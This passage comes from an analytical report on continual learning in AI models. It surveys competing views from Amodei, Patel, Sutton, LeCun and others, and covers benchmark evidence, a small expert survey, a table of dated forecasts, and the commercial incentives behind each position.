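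The length of context this requires is a practical problem. If a million tokens correspond to two weeks of work, six months would take 13 million, and the key-value cache in the theory section's example would exceed 4 TB. Amodei calls this an engineering problem, but he concedes that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, and that training on longer contexts may be harder.

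Several commentators agree with him that models can do most of their learning in context. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a LessWrong survey and collection of forecasts, quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI as recommending "more context and more horsepower". Daniel Paleka proposes a long context, a file for all useful feedback, and separate "skill" files for sections that grow too long. The policy writer Dean Ball reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recalled a data-cleaning problem from a project two months earlier and planned around it. Such reports show that useful recall happens, but not how often or how much time it saves overall.

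Models can also recall things that aren't relevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored, and predicts that better use of notes will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. However, *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from August 2026, criticizes Claude's memory feature for relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

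The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 supports Amodei's claim that training can improve learning within a context. But each game in the benchmark takes a person minutes, so the scores can't show whether the improvement extends to six months of work.

### The forecast for 2026

In December 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would probably get solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. He didn't define "satisfying", and he doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the outcome since.

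If the forecast means that deployed models keep learning by updating their weights without forgetting, no public evidence shows that it came true. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes continual learning in August as "entirely explicit", meaning it consists of text files and the software that inserts them into the context, and presents nightly weight updates as a vision for the future. In October, Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still listed continuous learning among the unsolved problems. Cursor's frequent updates are only a partial exception, because all its users share one model.

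Research hasn't settled the matter either. By 26 November, The Rio Times had found no independent replication of the experiment in which a Qwen model edited its own weights, and nobody had tried the method on larger systems. Companies may have better unreleased methods, but outsiders can't check.

The forecast looks better if notes and context count as learning. In February 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted, according to *Perspectives on continual learning*, that skills and context would be "plenty good enough" and that this would be clear within the year. Agents with memory have since become common, and most of the tests described earlier found that memory helped. But the best system on Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and nobody has published results for the newest models, so it isn't yet clear whether skills and context are enough.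 Amodei's own estimate of one or two years runs until early 2028.

### Returning the lessons to the weights

Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers, made the opposing case in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He begins with the argument for scale. Models need perhaps a million times as many examples as people do, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. If a model then learns quickly within each session, and its context can hold six months of work, its weights may never need to change.

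He begins his objection by pointing out that reinforcement learning needs both a reliable way to check the result and many attempts at the same task from the same starting point. A company can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair. It can also easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build copies of popular websites, though this currently takes a lot of labour.

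Patel thinks this helps to explain why models have been slower to learn ordinary computer use than coding. Even so, Amodei said in February that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. Patel expects models to get much better at computer use once they can build accurate copies of applications.

He sees no such solution for starting a business, winning court cases or running an election campaign. The result may take years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed. A campaign also produces only one result for thousands of decisions, so a method such as GRPO has nothing to compare. To do such work well, a model must learn a lot from little real experience, which current training does badly.

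Practice in simulators might still produce a general skill that works in politics or business. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he doubts it. He takes Amodei's remark about long contexts as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't carry over well to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was talking about the length of the input, not the length of the task.

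Patel's last argument applies even if models learn very well in context, because those lessons are lost unless they reach the weights. He estimates that 30–50% of a leading company's computing power goes to serving users, without improving the model. Yet a model encounters real organisations, and makes the mistakes that matter there, only when it is in use. A cache that grew with every user's experience would become unmanageable. Patel adds that people compress what they learn, which helps them find general rules, whereas a model's context is more like the memory of someone who can recite tables of random numbers.

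The evidence for that benefit of compression is weak so far. In the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues and by Gou and colleagues, moving information into the weights didn't reliably turn it into general rules. Better training methods may change this.

Mowshowitz objects that companies release better models every few months, so a customer whose lessons are in the old weights must either train them into each new model or stay one model behind. Notes can move to the new model at once. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to an earlier essay by Patel, he also argues that memory and LoRA adapters could teach a model someone's preferences, with occasional fine-tuning of the whole system. The economist Samuel Hammond agrees that frequent releases leave less to gain from weight updates, but he expects future systems to condense a session's cache into a small weight change, which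 developers could test against the original model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the gap between models and people is one of degree. Models are worse at judging whether their own work went well and they learn less from each update, but they are improving at both. If he is right, reinforcement learning on real work could gradually become practical without any new principle.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel in November 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck, and said that reinforcement learning yields "a relatively small amount of learning" for the computing power it uses. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, doing ten times as much reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by only 9% when it takes up 1% of the budget, but makes the total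 5.5 times as large when it takes up half. This suggests that progress from scale could become expensive, but ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen steeply since then, and there is no sign in them that progress has stopped.

An expert can believe that current AI is missing something and still expect human-level AI soon. Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with Demis Hassabis, summarises him as saying in June that long contexts can't provide long-term intelligence, and that agents also need memory, consolidation and protection against forgetting. But according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind until August, told The Wall Street Journal Magazine in the autumn that he expected human-level AI within two to three years.

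### Learning without a separate training phase

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers the term "continual learning" redundant because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn throughout their lives from their own experience. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, as Amodei did. But in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says large language models are only roughly a quarter of intelligence.

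Sutton and Javed's main argument is the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. Whatever a model learns in training is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting, no matter how large the model is. The hypothesis doesn't settle where the corrections should be stored. An agent with frozen weights that notices a renamed database table and writes down the new name has also corrected its approximation. Their argument also requires that notes and context can't hold all the corrections that matter.

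Their proposals build on continual backpropagation. Backpropagation is the standard way of computing the gradients for training a neural network. During long training on changing data, some of the network's units (its artificial neurons) stop responding or become nearly useless, and this contributes to loss of plasticity. Continual backpropagation takes ordinary gradient steps but adds a form of maintenance:

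1. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output.
2. Every so often, it replaces a few of the least useful units with fresh ones, whose incoming weights are random.
3. It sets the fresh units' outgoing weights to zero, so that they don't disturb the output at first, and protects them from replacement until they have had time to learn.

If a unit's signal averages 0.5 and its outgoing weight is 0.02, the unit adds only about 0.01 to the next unit's input, so replacing it does the network little harm. The new unit adds nothing at first, but training can make it useful.

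This keeps a network able to learn but doesn't necessarily keep it from forgetting. A unit that matters only for the annual accounts may look useless in July, and replacing it would erase a skill the agent needs in January. Sutton says that the ideas behind the algorithm make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but confirming this would require running a large agent for a long time. Oak Lab aims to build a model with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

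Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik put more emphasis on how an agent decides what to learn from. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* describes their three-part proposal from March 2026. System A learns by observing and predicting, as language models do in pre-training. It scales well but can't distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, which reveals causes but takes a great many attempts. System M monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction errors, and controls what the agent attends to, whether it explores, and which of the other two systems learns.

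A child learning to walk combines all three systems. She watches other people, tries to copy them, and practises more when an attempt surprises her. Engineers currently do System M's job for AI by choosing the data and deciding when to train.

Systems A and B would keep learning throughout an agent's life, but System M would stay fixed. An outer process would improve System M across millions of simulated lifetimes by favouring agents that learn quickly in varied environments. So even this proposal relies on a learning procedure trained in advance, much like the meta-learning in the theory section. The proposal would also need fast simulators with realistic physics and social behaviour. Patel doubts that anyone can build these for politics or business, and Sutton and Javed think the world will always be more complex than a simulator. Critics of current training therefore disagree about whether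 simulation can prepare an agent for real life.

Some of the components are starting to appear. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. The model adapts while the robot is planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

The difficulty may lie in making the components work together. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that an agent should combine to learn by reinforcement throughout its life. These include limits on memory and computation, the ability to connect a result with an action taken long before, and planning on several timescales. The agent must also learn without anyone announcing when a new task begins or resetting the environment after a mistake. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent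 shows all ten.

Success on separate tests doesn't guarantee such an agent, because a solution to one problem can rely on ignoring another. For example, an agent can avoid forgetting by storing its whole past. The experiments in earlier sections also had conveniences that a workplace lacks. Continual Learning Bench divides work into clearly separate tasks, and the Apple experiments gave the agent 16 fresh copies of each environment. But Meinert and colleagues call their list "opinionated" and say an agent might learn continually without meeting every item, and a useful office assistant could probably meet fewer of them.

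### Scaling up what already exists

A more optimistic view is that researchers have already found the main ingredients and only need to combine them and scale them up. Fast-weight memories take in new information, self-distillation moves it into lasting weights, and sparse updates limit the damage to old knowledge. Most published tests used models far smaller than the leading ones. If these methods also work at full size, progress could be sudden, because companies already have the computing power to use them. People in the field call such unused potential an overhang.

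*AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an October 2025 essay quoted in *Perspectives on continual learning*, comes close to this view. It calls long-term memory the only broad area in which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero. It predicts that solving this will take a breakthrough, but perhaps only an ordinary one, on the scale of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Some founders are betting on a similar advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram says that a weak grasp of new and changing contexts now holds models back more than a lack of raw intelligence does, and that models should learn these contexts deeply in their weights.

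However, the results of the small experiments may not hold up over longer periods, since none of them covered months of an agent's own work. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones when they learn something new, in which case scale would make forgetting worse.

Suitable training data may also be scarce, because books and web pages seldom record someone failing at a task, getting feedback and doing better the next week. AI companies now have such records from millions of agent sessions, which they can use if their customers allow it. Access to this data would make an overhang more plausible for those companies than for the academic groups that publish most of the research.

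### A small survey and some dated forecasts

*Perspectives on continual learning* surveyed AI safety researchers and received ten responses, one of which its authors kept private. The five named respondents work or study at METR, Redwood Research, the University of Toronto and McGill University. The survey called an agent an effective continual learner to the extent that it

- "undergoes online, persistent updates during deployment";
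- learns new capabilities efficiently from those updates;
- doesn't catastrophically forget its existing capabilities.

Five of the seven people who answered gave less than a 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those five gave less than 30%. But four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI would learn continually. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do the tasks that make up most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of the world's wages.

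The answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. One respondent gave widespread agents a 40% chance but would have given about 65% to working prototypes held back by cost, reliability or security. Another expected the agents to take 10–15 years. The respondents were few and the authors chose them, so the results are weak evidence of the field's average opinion. They do show that people who have thought about the subject can disagree widely.

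Individual forecasts vary as much, partly because they are about different things:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | continual learning "solved in a satisfying way" | probably 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | a single model learns on the job | good chance within one or two years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | AI learns any office job as well as a person | 50% by the end of 2028 |
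| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any office job as well as a person | 50% by 2032 |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | agents overcome several weaknesses, including this one | about a decade |

Kokotajlo's date is earlier than Patel's mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research once it outperforms human programmers. Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says something like this has begun. He credits the recent leap in Google's models to earlier models helping develop their successors (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Faster research could bring a solution sooner, but it also makes waiting for the next model more attractive than teaching the present one.

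In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, the leading model updates its weights daily by early 2027. Cursor already updates its coding model more often than that, but the improvements have been modest. The frequency of updates evidently matters less than how much the model learns from each one.

### Facts, definitions and interests

Some of these disagreements are about words. Patel uses "continual learning" to mean weight updates from deployment, while Mowshowitz expects skills and context to solve continual learning. An agent that does a job twice as fast thanks to its notes would support Mowshowitz's forecast without meeting Patel's definition. Lambert thinks language models will learn continually, but not in the way people do. The survey's definition also drew objections in two comments because it seemed to exclude a model that writes skills for itself.

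Patel and Amodei also disagree about when AI will pass the same test. Patel's example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a person would, whether it stores that knowledge in notes or weights. Amodei guessed in February that this was one to three years away, with about even odds, whereas Patel's earlier median forecast for office work in general was 2032.

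Most of the facts that would decide between these positions can be measured. One is whether practice on tasks with quick, reliable feedback makes models better at work whose results take months to appear. *Coasean economics of agent swarms* judged in August that efforts to extend reinforcement learning beyond easily checked tasks weren't "hugely paying off", but newer models have appeared since. Another is whether in-context learning still works with tens of millions of tokens of real experience. A third is whether weight updates can teach general rules from a few attempts, and keep doing so after hundreds of updates.

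Most of the people quoted have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells frozen models with text-based memory, and Amodei argued in the same interview that these could earn trillions of dollars without continual learning. Sutskever, Sutton, Javed and Lin run or founded companies that would benefit if current methods fell short. The paper by Meinert and colleagues has nine authors, five of whom work at FractalBrain. Patel's podcast has taken sponsorship from Labelbox, which sells training environments for reinforcement learning, though his June argument goes against that interest.

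Investors have another reason to want models that learn their users' habits, which is that customers would be less likely to leave. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, writes that today's models are largely interchangeable, but that customers who left a product after months of teaching it would have to start again. Customers can take plain-text notes to a competitor more easily than trained weights, so companies may keep more customers by storing what a model learns in its weights, even if notes would serve those customers better.
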